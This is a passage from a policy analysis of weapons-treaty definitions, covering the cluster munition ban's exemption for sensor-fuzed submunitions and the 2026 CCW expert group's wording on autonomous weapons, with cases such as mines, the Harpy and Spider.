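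He combined the proposals, so that a weapon had to satisfy all the tests he kept. Each exemption might have protected a large class of weapons on its own, but together they protected very few. The M85 had a self-destruct mechanism, but it was mechanical, and the weapon could not search for a target. Britain's M73, a submunition that helicopters fire in rockets, met the limit on numbers because each rocket carried only nine, but it had no sensors. Swedish and Spanish types with electronic fuses also failed, despite a late Spanish attempt to save them.

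MacKay's first text had four conditions and no weight limits. Dullum had suggested using weight to simplify the definition and close loopholes, and France saw that an upper limit would let it keep the APACHE, a missile that attacks runways with heavy submunitions. MacKay left weight out because some delegations seemed confused about its purpose. Norway reintroduced the idea in the second week with an explanatory paper, and the final text has both an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit, 20 kilograms, is in the main definition, so heavier submunitions are exempt without meeting any of the five conditions. This lends some support to Rosert's charge of circularity, since France had argued for an upper limit and had a particular weapon to protect.

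The drafters also had to close a loophole in the word "munition". In the wars in South-East Asia, American aircraft had carried dispensers, boxes that released small explosives while staying attached to the aircraft. One B-52 bomber with two dispensers could drop 77,040 small grenades. A lawyer could argue that a dispenser was part of the aircraft and therefore not a cluster munition. Article 1 extends the ban to small explosives released from dispensers fixed to aircraft. At Britain's request, the definition of these explosives excludes anything self-propelled, to avoid accidentally banning ordinary rocket pods.

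Those who wanted a ban without exemptions never endorsed the exemption in principle. MacKay persuaded them to discuss what a hypothetical exemption might look like, and as its terms narrowed, they found it harder to reject. Some campaigners were angry that their own negotiators had helped to write it under a banner that read "NO exceptions". But the negotiators had got a narrower exemption than they had dared to hope for.

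### How two sensor-fuzed weapons fare

The SMArt 155 is a German artillery shell, and the CBU-105 is an American bomb made by Textron. Both contain sensor-fuzed submunitions, which search for vehicles by themselves, but the treaty allows the shell and bans the bomb.

A gun crew fires the SMArt 155 at an area where it expects to find armoured vehicles. The shell ejects two submunitions above that area, each on a parachute that makes it rotate as it falls, so that its infrared and radar sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. A processor compares the sensor readings with a stored target profile, the pattern that a tank or similar vehicle should produce. If they match, the submunition detonates a charge that turns a metal plate into a slug and drives it through the vehicle's roof. If the sensors find no target, the submunition destroys itself.

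The CBU-105 opens in the air and releases ten cylinders on parachutes. Near the ground, a small rocket motor lifts and spins each cylinder, which throws out four discs, making forty in all. Each disc scans the ground with infrared and laser sensors and fires a metal slug downwards when it detects a vehicle. A disc that finds no target is meant to destroy itself or become inert. With either weapon, the crew chooses the area and time of the attack, but the sensors determine which vehicle is hit.

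| Condition | SMArt 155 | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Yes, two | No, forty |
| Each over four kilograms | Yes | No |
| Each designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Exempt | Banned |

The American bomb meets every condition except those on number and weight. It would still have too many submunitions if one counted the ten cylinders instead of the forty discs, because the treaty requires fewer than ten. Borrie reports that Textron sent representatives to brief officials and campaigners, and argued that its weapon attacks individual targets and has several back-ups to make it harmless if it fails.

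The limits on number and weight have a humanitarian purpose. At a failure rate of 10 percent, ten SMArt shells would leave two duds, while ten CBU-105 bombs would leave forty. Smaller submunitions are also easier for a child to pick up. But the exact cut-offs suited the governments that negotiated the treaty in Dublin, which did not include the United States. Germany had the SMArt 155, and France and Sweden had the similar BONUS shell. French and Norwegian officials had held talks before Dublin, partly because both wanted to keep sensor-fuzed shells of this kind legal.

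### An exemption for weapons that find their own targets

Under the third condition, the treaty bans a shell with two heavy submunitions and excellent electronic safeguards if the submunitions explode wherever they land, but may allow the same shell if each submunition can search for a vehicle and fire at it. The treaty therefore exempts some weapons partly because they select their own targets. Whether they also count as autonomous weapons depends on definitions that governments are still negotiating.

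Supporters of the exemption have a strong case. The French Ogre shell, of the same calibre as the SMArt 155, scattered 63 submunitions over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, and they exploded whether or not anything military was beneath them. A sensor-fuzed submunition is designed to fire only when it detects a vehicle, and to strike only that vehicle. At a failure rate of 10 percent, ten Ogre shells would leave 63 duds, while ten SMArt shells would leave two. Norwegian People's Aid, which has cleared submunitions in more than 20 countries, now recommends sensor-fuzed weapons as one alternative to cluster munitions.

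The third condition requires each submunition to detect and engage a "single target object", but it does not require that object to be military. A submunition that picks out a bus and destroys it meets the condition. The drafters were trying to prevent wide-area effects and duds, and they included no test of whether a sensor can tell an army lorry from a civilian one.

Four years later, the British group Article 36, which works on the review of weapons, raised this problem in *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012). The paper points out that nobody had made clear to what extent the heat of a civilian vehicle might set off the SMArt 155, the BONUS or the American bomb. Its listed contact is Moyes, who had helped negotiate the 2008 definition and was now questioning part of what it allowed. He and his colleagues doubted that any technology could reliably distinguish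 military from civilian vehicles. They argued that without such technology, armies have to keep civilians out of the area altogether. The alternative is to accept weapons that move through an area and hit vehicles at random, as long as a commander judged beforehand that the expected harm was proportionate.

Article 36 complained that outsiders lacked the data to know whether these weapons had hit civilian vehicles, but it did not show that they had. Under the principle behind Article 2, this lack of data should have counted against an exemption. In Dublin, however, critics again bore part of the burden of proof. Shortly before the conference, MacKay told Borrie he would ask governments that opposed every exemption, "Can you point to problems that have arisen from this weapon?" That was a fair question about the M85, which had left duds all over southern Lebanon, but much less fair about sensor-fuzed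 munitions, since armies had barely used them. The American bomb, for instance, had been used in combat only in very small numbers by 2009.

Article 2(2)(c) opens with the purpose of the five characteristics, which is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The coalition's negotiators saw this as a further safeguard, arguing that a weapon could meet all five conditions and still be illegal if it had those effects in practice. This reading might rule out a sensor-fuzed shell that left many duds, but it would be hard to apply to one that worked perfectly and struck the wrong vehicle.

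### The CCW's attempt to ban by date

CCW members tried to write their own rules on cluster munitions at the same time. Their one-page working definition of January 2008 had 40 pairs of square brackets around disputed words, which allowed more than 50 different versions, according to Borrie. With American support, they continued negotiating after the Convention on Cluster Munitions was adopted. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* noted that the negotiating mandate would run out at the end of 2011.

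A draft protocol that states considered in November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1 January 1980. Manufacturers normally record the production date, so an inspector can check it without test-firing the weapon. The rule would also have covered large old stockpiles in countries that had refused to join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. But a submunition's age is a poor guide to the harm it does. The M85 submunitions that Israel fired in 2006 were only about fifteen years old, so the draft would not have banned them, although around one in ten failed to explode.

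Disarmament Insight's *Will the CCW give birth to a mouse or a monster?* (2011) reported that two days before the review conference ended, it was still uncertain whether members would reach consensus. They failed to because some fifty states, many of which had joined or signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions, rejected the draft on the grounds that it would have given new legal approval to weapons they had just agreed to ban. The consensus rule, which had helped owners of cluster munitions avoid negotiations on a ban in 2006, thus allowed the ban's supporters to stop a weaker treaty in 2011.

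## How is autonomy being defined now, and which old disputes have returned?

Under the same consensus rule, the Expert Group needed a description of autonomous weapons that no CCW member would block. Paragraph 25 of its September 2026 report gives that description. The opening sentence covers combinations of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target, and kill, without a human operator stepping in. Sub-paragraphs deal with targets that people pick in advance (a), attacks in which nobody dies (b) and later changes to the wording (c).

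The table compares this text with a draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The final wording of the opening sentence comes from a quotation by the international lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

| | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" |
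| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Effect | Not in the opening sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role | No intervention by an operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention "by a human being operating the system" |
| (a) Targets set in advance | The system still counts if an operator sets target parameters | It still counts if people set a category of targets, but not if they determine the specific target or group |
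| (b) Use that kills nobody | The system still counts | The system still counts |
| (c) Later changes | The description may change, and some types of system may be excluded | The description may change |

### Where a weapon system ends

In earlier drafts, the words "functionally integrated" limited which equipment counted as part of the weapon. Sari explains that a component qualified only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon. Mexico and Brazil cared about a different point, that the parts of a system need not be in one place. The British delegate complained that "functionally integrated" had no accepted definition, and the American delegate said that it "really doesn't work for us".

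On 31 August the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, replaced the phrase with plainer words about components that operate together. He believed they meant the same thing, according to the automatic transcript of that afternoon's debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

Sari doubts it, because engineers design a launcher for its missile, but the sensors, computers and weapons in a military network can combine loosely, and differently each time. One sensor may spot a vehicle, a second may confirm it and a distant battery may fire. An hour later, other machines may do the same three jobs, so nobody can be sure in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

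Sari is more worried about the word "capable." He argues that, read literally, it may cover individual sensors and computers merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its members to check whether new weapons are lawful, so under this reading they might have to review equipment that is not a weapon. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended such a broad definition, though he does not call it a mistake.

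The grammar counts against the most extreme version of his reading, because "is capable of" describes the whole combination, which must include at least one weapon, rather than each component. The United States had pressed for this point, and Australia understood that the group did not intend to cover software that only supplies information to a weapon. But the opening sentence gives no test for deciding which sensors belong to a combination that qualifies. The cluster munition negotiators solved a small version of this problem, dispensers fixed to aircraft, by naming the dispensers, but nobody can name every device that might one day join a military network.

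### Three functions and an absent operator

A system meets the description only if it can identify, select and engage targets. Italy's delegate stressed that it must be autonomous in all three functions, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 31 August. France added that a system falls outside the description if a human does the targeting. South Africa wanted the text to read "positively identify", to build in some certainty about targets. That would probably have backfired, because a crude system that fired without positively identifying anything could have escaped the description.

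The last clause seems to have changed little since December. But the words "capable of" now apply to it, so a system counts if it can work without an operator, even when one is present. A drone whose crew can either approve each strike or leave the choice to software would be covered even on days when the crew approves every strike. Under the landmine treaty, by contrast, a Claymore's status depends on how soldiers have set it up. A ministry could apply the capability rule to its inventory without predicting what crews will do. Software complicates this, because the wording does not settle whether a drone that lacks only an update is already "capable".

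In his revision of 31 August, In den Bosch dropped the word "can" and described components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target. Delegates knew the change mattered. Ireland objected that "to" might refer to the designers' intent instead of the system's actual effects. Britain, Russia and the United States also asked him to restore "can". Israel preferred "to", and India, which had earlier proposed "designed to", was also happy with it.

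### The return of "primarily"

China went furthest in this direction, proposing to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of an autonomous device that marks or lights up targets and might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill somebody. In den Bosch replied that intentions are not always clear and that armies often use weapons in ways their designers never intended. He cited the 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot at aircraft but proved superb against tanks.

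The ICRC had objected to "primarily" in the landmine talks for the same reason. China's wording would have left even more room for evasion. A drone that attacks vehicles kills the people inside, but its maker could truthfully say that its primary purpose is to destroy vehicles. A German army paper of October 2019, which Maya Brehm criticised in a policy note for Article 36, had also used the word. The army wanted to concentrate on weapons "primarily intended" for use against persons, which left out those meant for use against tanks or ships and those with several purposes.

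Shortly before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch read out the understandings on which it had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The characterization, he said, does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for or on its primary function, and the group had considered proposals in those terms and not adopted them.

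This goes further than the Mine Ban Treaty, which kept the word "designed" and so excluded duds. A capability test does not exclude accidents in this way, and China had a point, because the test does not specify how likely a death has to be. An ordinary flare would still be excluded because it does not identify or select anything.

A statement by a chair is also weaker than treaty text. The landmine treaty's drafters wrote the substance of Germany's uncontested statement about "primarily" into Article 2 rather than rely on the statement. No delegation disputed In den Bosch's reading when he invited comments, but one that prefers "designed primarily" can reopen the matter at any time before 2028. Governments that want capability to remain the test should therefore try to get it into the text by then.

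### How much the word "lethal" excludes

"Lethal" is part of the Expert Group's name and mandate. Panama's delegate pointed out that the term has no basis in international humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property. South Korea, Greece, Israel and the United States nevertheless wanted it in the opening sentence. In den Bosch offered "with lethal force" and admitted that he needed the phrase to get consensus. Switzerland suggested "with force" and Brazil "physical force". According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Belgium's delegate called the word "lethal" a major concession already and feared that the addition would exclude cyber weapons and weapons designed to be less than lethal.

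The group settled on engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which seems worse than "lethal force" because it describes an outcome. Pakistan had warned days earlier that under such wording nobody could classify a weapon until it had fired. In den Bosch had made the same objection, but his recorded understanding mostly resolves it. He stated that "capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, so a weapon has to be able to kill but need not do so in a given attack. Sub-paragraph (b) supports this, since a system that can kill still counts when its user only wounds someone or wrecks a radar.

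The word "lethal" excludes few ordinary weapons, because almost any weapon that can destroy a vehicle can also kill its driver. It does exclude systems that can only injure or stun, whereas the landmine treaty also covers mines that incapacitate or injure. France answered, correctly, that humanitarian law applies to a weapon whether or not it fits the characterization, but a weapon that doesn't fit would escape any new rules that governments add.

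### Who has chosen the target?

Sub-paragraph (a) caused the most trouble, because people make some choice about targets in advance with every weapon. Under the December draft, a system still counted as autonomous if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. By the summer, two sentences had replaced that one. The first includes systems even if people have programmed a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or, as In den Bosch proposed to word it, the "specific group of targets". If "enemy tanks in this district" were a specific group, a drone that hunted for tanks there would not be autonomous.

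On 1 September, Norway's delegate gave examples of what counts as a specific target or a specific group. One enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out each tank, because the tanks are together in space and time. But three identified combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, and neither are enemy vehicles in general.

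The ICRC, Bangladesh and others wanted to reorder the phrase as "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine every member. In den Bosch declined because the word "group" would then be redundant. The understanding he recorded on 4 September is close to Norway's. A specific group is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon.

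The distinction between targeting a particular convoy and targeting a category of objects works at launch but weakens with time. Ireland warned that the longer a system operates, the less reliable the operator's original judgment about the target becomes. An hour after launch, the convoy may have split up, or ambulances may have joined it.

To meet this concern, In den Bosch proposed that personnel should also have to determine "the moment of engagement". This drew immediate objections from the other side. Singapore pointed out that no crew can fix exactly when a missile or torpedo will strike. Türkiye argued that the change would make the definition cover loitering munitions, which circle until they attack, even where a human had designated the target. China observed that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement"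 instead, the United States preferred "the timing of the attack", and Singapore wanted to require only that personnel take the anticipated circumstances into account. The understandings that In den Bosch recorded three days later cover who determines the group, but not how long a system may search for it.

### Exclusions left for later

The December version of sub-paragraph (c) allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Czechia's delegate said his government had in mind systems such as air and missile defences and devices that protect vehicles by shooting down incoming projectiles, all of which must react very quickly. The concern is reasonable, since a battery that fires at any incoming missile selects its targets from within a category. Italy was content to postpone such exclusions until governments negotiate an instrument.

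A broad description with room for exclusions resembles the structure of the cluster munition treaty. But the negotiators in Dublin could have outvoted a government that failed to justify its exemption. In the CCW, a government that wants an exclusion can block the whole text until it gets one. The others must then persuade it or give in, so the burden of proof moves back to those who want the weapon covered.

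Türkiye joined the consensus but qualified its support in a statement on the last day. Its delegate said the characterization was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. She accepted the report only as a technical reference that creates no new legal obligations. Türkiye read "must" throughout the text as restating duties that each state already had, and noted that it had never joined Additional Protocol I. It also denied that human judgment and control require constant direct control of a weapon, and repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Governments that agreed on paragraph 25 may therefore still disagree about what to use it for.

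### Target profiles and the landmine formula

Richard Moyes, who had helped negotiate the cluster munition definition, proposed a different starting point in a 2019 paper for Article 36. He divided weapons by what the commander specifies. With a rifle or an ordinary shell, a person decides where and when to apply force. With landmines, some torpedoes, missile defences and sensor-fuzed munitions, a person specifies only what kind of thing to hit, and the sensors determine where and when.

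Each weapon in the second group needs a target profile, the set of conditions under which it applies force. The profile may be a weight above 10 kilograms for an anti-personnel mine, a sound for a torpedo, or a radar signature for an anti-missile system. Moyes distinguished the profile from the user's intended targets. A soldier may lay a mine for enemy infantry, but the mine's profile includes anything heavy enough, such as a child. Commanders need to know what else fits the profile before they can judge whether an attack would be lawful.

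This approach avoids an argument that had held up the talks for years, over whether a weapon is "autonomous" or only "automatic". Moyes accepted that predictability matters, but thought governments should describe the whole category before dividing it. He would then ban systems that can change their own profiles, that have profiles users cannot understand, or that target people. Users of all other systems would have to limit the area and duration of each attack. His idea is easiest to apply to simple weapons such as mines, whose profile is the pressure needed to trigger them. A system that recognises images may put several layers of processing between the sensor and the decision to fire, which makes it much harder to list what will match its profile.

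In its August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the ICRC combined the target profile with the older treaty's wording. It endorsed paragraph 25 as a workable definition and proposed banning some of the weapons that the paragraph covers. The ban would stop governments from developing or using autonomous systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or systems whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons".

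The first part repeats the landmine formula almost word for word, and suits a weapon that waits for somebody to come near. The second part covers a weapon that searches for its targets. A drone might search camera images for a human outline, a gesture or a particular face, and its makers could argue that a match in the data triggered it, not anybody's presence. The reference to target profiles rules out that argument. Mines still need the first part, because a weight of 10 kilograms does not obviously "represent" a person, even though a person will set off the mine. The ICRC also wrote "designed or used", so an army could not avoid the ban by using an anti-vehicle system against people.

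One old dispute would survive. Suppose a system's target profile represents vehicles, so it searches for warm engines, but it sometimes fires at people around a campfire. Governments would have to decide whether it was "designed or used" to be triggered by people, a question they never settled for the tilt rod.

The ICRC gave several reasons for singling out weapons that target people. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces, armed groups and criminals might also acquire them. Brehm's note adds that a sensor can detect a gun but cannot reliably establish whether its owner is taking part in the fighting. If an army responds by clearing everyone out of an area, people who remain may have to prove they are not targets. Governments have previously banned the use of certain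 weapons against people, including exploding bullets and blinding lasers.

The obvious reply is that machines may come to distinguish soldiers from civilians better than frightened young men do. In 1997 delegates could set aside Australia's exemption for mines that affect only combatants, partly because nobody was building one, but governments can no longer count on that. Brehm dismisses the prospect of such machines as an imaginary technical fix. That is too quick, because better sensors would weaken the argument that machines will mistake civilians for soldiers. Her other objection, that a person should decide to kill another for reasons he can explain, would remain. Supporters of a ban on targeting people would be wise to rely on both arguments.

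Sri Lanka and the Holy See backed such a prohibition on 31 August. The call was still on the ICRC's blog in December, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). The working paper also proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may no longer be carrying them when the weapon arrives.

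### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

A ban on targeting people would fit into what delegates call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. In the December draft, the prohibitions covered systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully, along with any use whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. For all other systems, states were to ensure human judgment and control, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Brazil endorsed the approach on behalf of 39 CCW members, including France, Germany and Pakistan.

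France's delegate explained that this allows a broad definition because the characterization only identifies which systems the instrument is about, and other provisions determine what happens to them. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a broader definition would have required members to give up more of their arsenals. Under a two-tier instrument, a missile defence system could meet the definition and stay in service under certain conditions. Germany also asked that the description err on the side of being too broad. Both countries had fought hard in Dublin over what the cluster munition ban would cover, so their acceptance of a broad definition this time is some evidence for the argument.

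China, Czechia, India, Israel and Türkiye, however, all tried to keep weapons out of the definition, even though it bans nothing by itself. A covered weapon might need extra legal reviews and tests, which cost money, and its users might have to accept limits on where and how long it operates. Governments also have to consider later treaties, because a prohibition added in 2028 or afterwards would apply to whatever the definition already covers.

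The 1996 landmine protocol let armies keep most of their anti-personnel mines, yet governments still inserted "primarily" into its definition of those mines. The two-tier approach makes a broad definition easier for states to accept, but it did not stop them from haggling over the wording in 1996.

Governments could accept the definition more easily in 2026 partly because the prohibitions add little to existing law. They cover weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and using those is already unlawful. The ICRC wanted its two proposals included so that the text would do more than restate existing law. Instead, the text became weaker during the final week. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing, and Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and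 others had weakened widely supported provisions, and that the final version no longer refers to design and development. If the drafters now add a real prohibition, such as the ICRC's ban on targeting people, governments will have a stronger reason to reopen "capable of" and "specific group of targets", because those words will then determine which weapons they have to give up.

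## Are mines and sensor-fuzed munitions autonomous weapons?

Paragraph 25 of the Expert Group's report covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator. A landmine kills without an operator, often years after the soldier who laid it has gone, but lawyers disagree about whether it selects a target.

The ICRC's December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Its definition rests on what triggers the strike: an autonomous weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that fits its target profile, and the user cannot know in advance who or what that will be. Weight counts as a sensor reading, so a mine with a pressure plate qualifies. The paper puts sensor-fuzed munitions, ships' close-in guns and some loitering munitions in the same category, whether or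 not they use artificial intelligence, but excludes command-detonated mines.

Others think mines are too simple to count as autonomous weapons. The German security researcher Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, argues that a tripwire mine "exists in only two states: off or on" and selects no targets. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that mines and booby-traps typically just react, without applying criteria or choosing between targets. He reports that delegations in the Expert Group widely regard such devices as outside the definition. The American delegation considered the CCW's 1996 protocol an adequate framework for them.

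The answer affects which precedents governments can cite. If mines are autonomous weapons, most countries have already banned one kind of autonomous weapon that targets people, and the ICRC cites the Mine Ban Treaty as such a precedent. But the same countries let armies keep anti-vehicle mines, and that would then be a precedent for letting machines select vehicles as targets.

### What "select" has to mean

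The American definition of an autonomous weapon also uses the word "select". *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes the researcher Heather Roff asking what that meant: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" Every mine qualifies if selecting only means detecting, since a pressure plate detects a foot, but almost no existing weapon qualifies if it means reasoning independently. According to Sari, Britain came close to the second reading in 2018, using the example of Phalanx, an American gun that has defended ships against missiles since 1980. Phalanx can search, evaluate threats, track and fire without an operator's input. British officials suggested that it could detect a target from parameters its controller had set, but could not select one by its own reasoning.

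Sari looks for a meaning between these extremes. He argues that to select is to choose between alternatives, which requires several candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision. A mine has no second candidate to reject, but the same is often true of weapons that he counts as autonomous. His main example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches an area for radars and compares their signals with a stored library of hostile ones. If it finds only one radar and the signal matches, it attacks that radar without having chosen it over another. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms of pressure to detonate also tests candidates against a criterion, though far more crudely, since a lorry will set it off and a pedestrian will not.

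Sauer distinguishes tripwire mines from anti-tank mines with sensors, which he thinks have a crude form of autonomy. His example is the German PARM, which is placed beside a tank's route and fires a shaped charge into its flank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable. Cars can cross the cable safely, but a tank compresses it enough to change the amount of light inside, which fires the mine. Sauer concedes that a heavy civilian lorry with a pebble stuck in its tyre might set it off too. The cable is a pressure gauge, so if PARM selects its targets, a buried anti-tank mine with a stiff pressure plate surely does too. Sauer's distinction works best for tripwires, which respond to almost anything that pulls on them.

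The Expert Group briefly discussed wording that might have settled the matter. A September 2025 draft, which Sari quotes, defined identifying a target as searching the surroundings for candidates and comparing each one with a stored profile. A pressure mine has a profile, but it hardly searches. The group had dropped this definition by December. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's debates, from simple detection to a legal finding that something is a military objective.

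Paragraph 25 therefore leaves room for both answers. The ICRC's approach has the advantage of following the legal problem, because a commander who lays a mine and one who launches a Harpy must both judge in advance whether a strike on an unknown target would be lawful. Its disadvantage is that it also includes the naval contact mines that governments regulated in 1907, which few diplomats have in mind when they discuss autonomous weapons.

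### Why the American directive leaves mines out

The United States avoids the question by excluding mines from its main policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. This edition took effect on 25 January 2023, and Sari still cited it in August 2026. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) also excluded mines.

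The list only determines which weapons have to follow the directive's procedures, so it is poor evidence either way about whether mines are autonomous. Along with mines, it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which American officials evidently consider autonomous, and unguided munitions, which nobody would call autonomous.

Exempting mines from the directive could matter more as they become more sophisticated. Under the directive, senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before they reach the troops. A mine that used a camera and machine learning to recognise tanks would not need that approval, although a drone with the same camera and software might.

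### Vehicle mines as a precedent

In March 2012, when CCW members returned to the subject of anti-vehicle mines, Article 36 warned that governments could extend the members' reasoning about these mines to armed machines that move around and strike vehicles. In earlier talks, members had not insisted that armies keep all civilians away from the mines, and had weighed military necessity against the risk to civilians case by case. This reasoning implied that no person was needed once a weapon had been deployed, even though some states required a "person in the loop" for attack decisions with other weapons.

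Sauer's article shows how existing anti-tank mines can serve as a precedent. He had argued that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, but now answers that for anti-tank mines this "is an already accepted practice". He imagines a successor to PARM that soldiers could switch off remotely and that would fire only at something with the weight, silhouette, heat, exhaust and sound of a Russian T-72 tank. Sauer acknowledges that an enemy might fool its sensors, and that engineers would have to decide whether to accept one false alarm in a million or only one in ten million. Even so, such a mine would probably endanger fewer civilians than the old one, and it would be odd to ban it while the old one stayed legal.

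Sauer rightly limits this argument to stationary weapons, because a mine's owner knows where it is and can at least try to keep civilians away, while a loitering munition may encounter any vehicle in a large area. The ICRC notes that armies use most autonomous weapons where no civilians are present, and that mines are the exception, with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences". That supports Article 36's warning. If vehicle mines are to be a precedent for mobile weapons, the lesson is that armies have to keep civilians out of the area, which armies with mines often failed to do.

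### Nine cases under three tests

The first column of answers below shows whether paragraph 25 covers a weapon. The second applies a "primary function" test, similar to one that China proposed as an extra condition and the Expert Group did not adopt. The third applies the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would cover only weapons that paragraph 25 covers, so any doubt in the first column also applies to the third.

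| Weapon | Does paragraph 25 cover it? | Is its primary function to kill people? | Would the ICRC's ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel pressure mine | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, if paragraph 25 covers it |
| Magnetic anti-vehicle mine | Disputed | No | Normally no |
| Russia's seismic POM-3 mine | Disputed, but probably | Yes | Yes, if paragraph 25 covers it |
| US Spider system, operator fires | Disputed if it also has a victim-activated mode, otherwise no | Yes | Disputed if it also has a victim-activated mode, otherwise no |
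| US Spider system, victim-activated | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if paragraph 25 covers it |
| SMArt 155 shell | Yes, but perhaps not in every attack | No | No |
| Ship's close-in gun | Yes, unless governments exempt it later | No | No |
| Loitering munition with its own target recognition | Yes | Depends on its targets | Only if it targets people |
| Drone that follows a target its operator chose | No, unless it can also find its own | Depends on its targets | No, unless it can also find people by itself |

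The pressure mine is a difficult case even for the primary function test. China's wording mentioned only death, but armies have often used small blast mines to maim, because a wounded soldier needs comrades to carry and treat him. A manufacturer could therefore deny that killing was the mine's main purpose. This defence fails under paragraph 25, because the mine only has to be capable of killing.

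A magnetic anti-vehicle mine detonates when a large mass of steel disturbs the earth's magnetic field around it. On Sauer's view it probably selects targets, while on Sari's it probably just reacts. Its target profile represents a vehicle, so the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not normally apply. If the fuse were so sensitive that a soldier's rifle could set it off, the argument over tilt rods would arise again. The mine would conflict with the ICRC's proposal to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because a civilian lorry could set it off too.

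The POM-3 is easier to classify as autonomous than a pressure mine. Russian forces scatter it by rocket, and Human Rights Watch reported its use in Ukraine in March 2022. It comes down by parachute, stands itself upright and pushes a seismic sensor into the ground. When the sensor detects footsteps, the mine launches a charge that explodes in the air. The mine therefore monitors its surroundings for a pattern, which comes close to the definition of identification that the Expert Group discussed in 2025. But the pattern shows only that somebody is walking nearby, and that person could be a farmer or a deminer. The mine's better sensing makes it more clearly autonomous but doesn't help it spare civilians.

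The SMArt 155's submunitions perform all three functions, but whether paragraph 25 covers the shell may depend on how gunners use it. If they fire at an area where they expect tanks, they have chosen only a category of targets, and the paragraph applies. If they fire at a particular column that an observer has identified, they may have determined a "specific group of targets", in which case the paragraph would not cover the shell.

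That is hard to reconcile with the understanding that In den Bosch recorded on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that any system with the mentioned capability counts when it is used. The two could be consistent if capability determined which weapons belong in the category and the exclusion then exempted particular attacks from its rules. But the text does not state this, and a ministry that keeps an inventory needs to know whether to include the shell.

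The ICRC's ban would not affect the SMArt 155, whose target profile represents vehicles, even though the vehicles' crews are likely to die. The ICRC's lawyers present this difference in treatment between weapons that target vehicles and weapons that target people as established practice. They cite the words "target object" in the cluster munition treaty's exemption, which commentators take to mean vehicles and equipment, not people.

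The close-in gun fits the description more clearly than it may seem. It could kill the crew of an aircraft, and sub-paragraph (b) covers such a weapon even when a particular use kills nobody, as is normal when the gun shoots down a missile. The gun still fits if a sailor supervises it and can stop it, because it can fire without him. Governments may still exempt defensive weapons later, as Czechia wants. The American directive already exempts them from its senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend against objects, not people.

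The Harpy attacks radars, so the ICRC's proposed ban would not cover it. The ban would cover a similar munition equipped with a camera and a target profile based on the human outline.

A drone that only follows its operator's chosen target is outside paragraph 25, and the ICRC's lawyers also leave out weapons that merely "lock on" to predefined targets. This holds even if the target is a person. But if the drone loses sight of a car behind a building and resumes the chase with a similar car on the other side, the software has in effect chosen a new target. Paragraph 25 covers software's ability to search for any car of that type, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

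### One munition with two ways to fire

The American companies Textron and Alliant Techsystems developed Spider for the US Army as an alternative to older anti-personnel mines. Soldiers place small units on the ground by hand. Each unit holds up to six grenade launchers and puts out tripwires. When someone disturbs a wire, the unit signals an operator at a remote control station, who decides whether to fire a grenade. In this mode the tripwires only alert the operator, so Spider is a command-detonated weapon, which the Mine Ban Treaty would allow.

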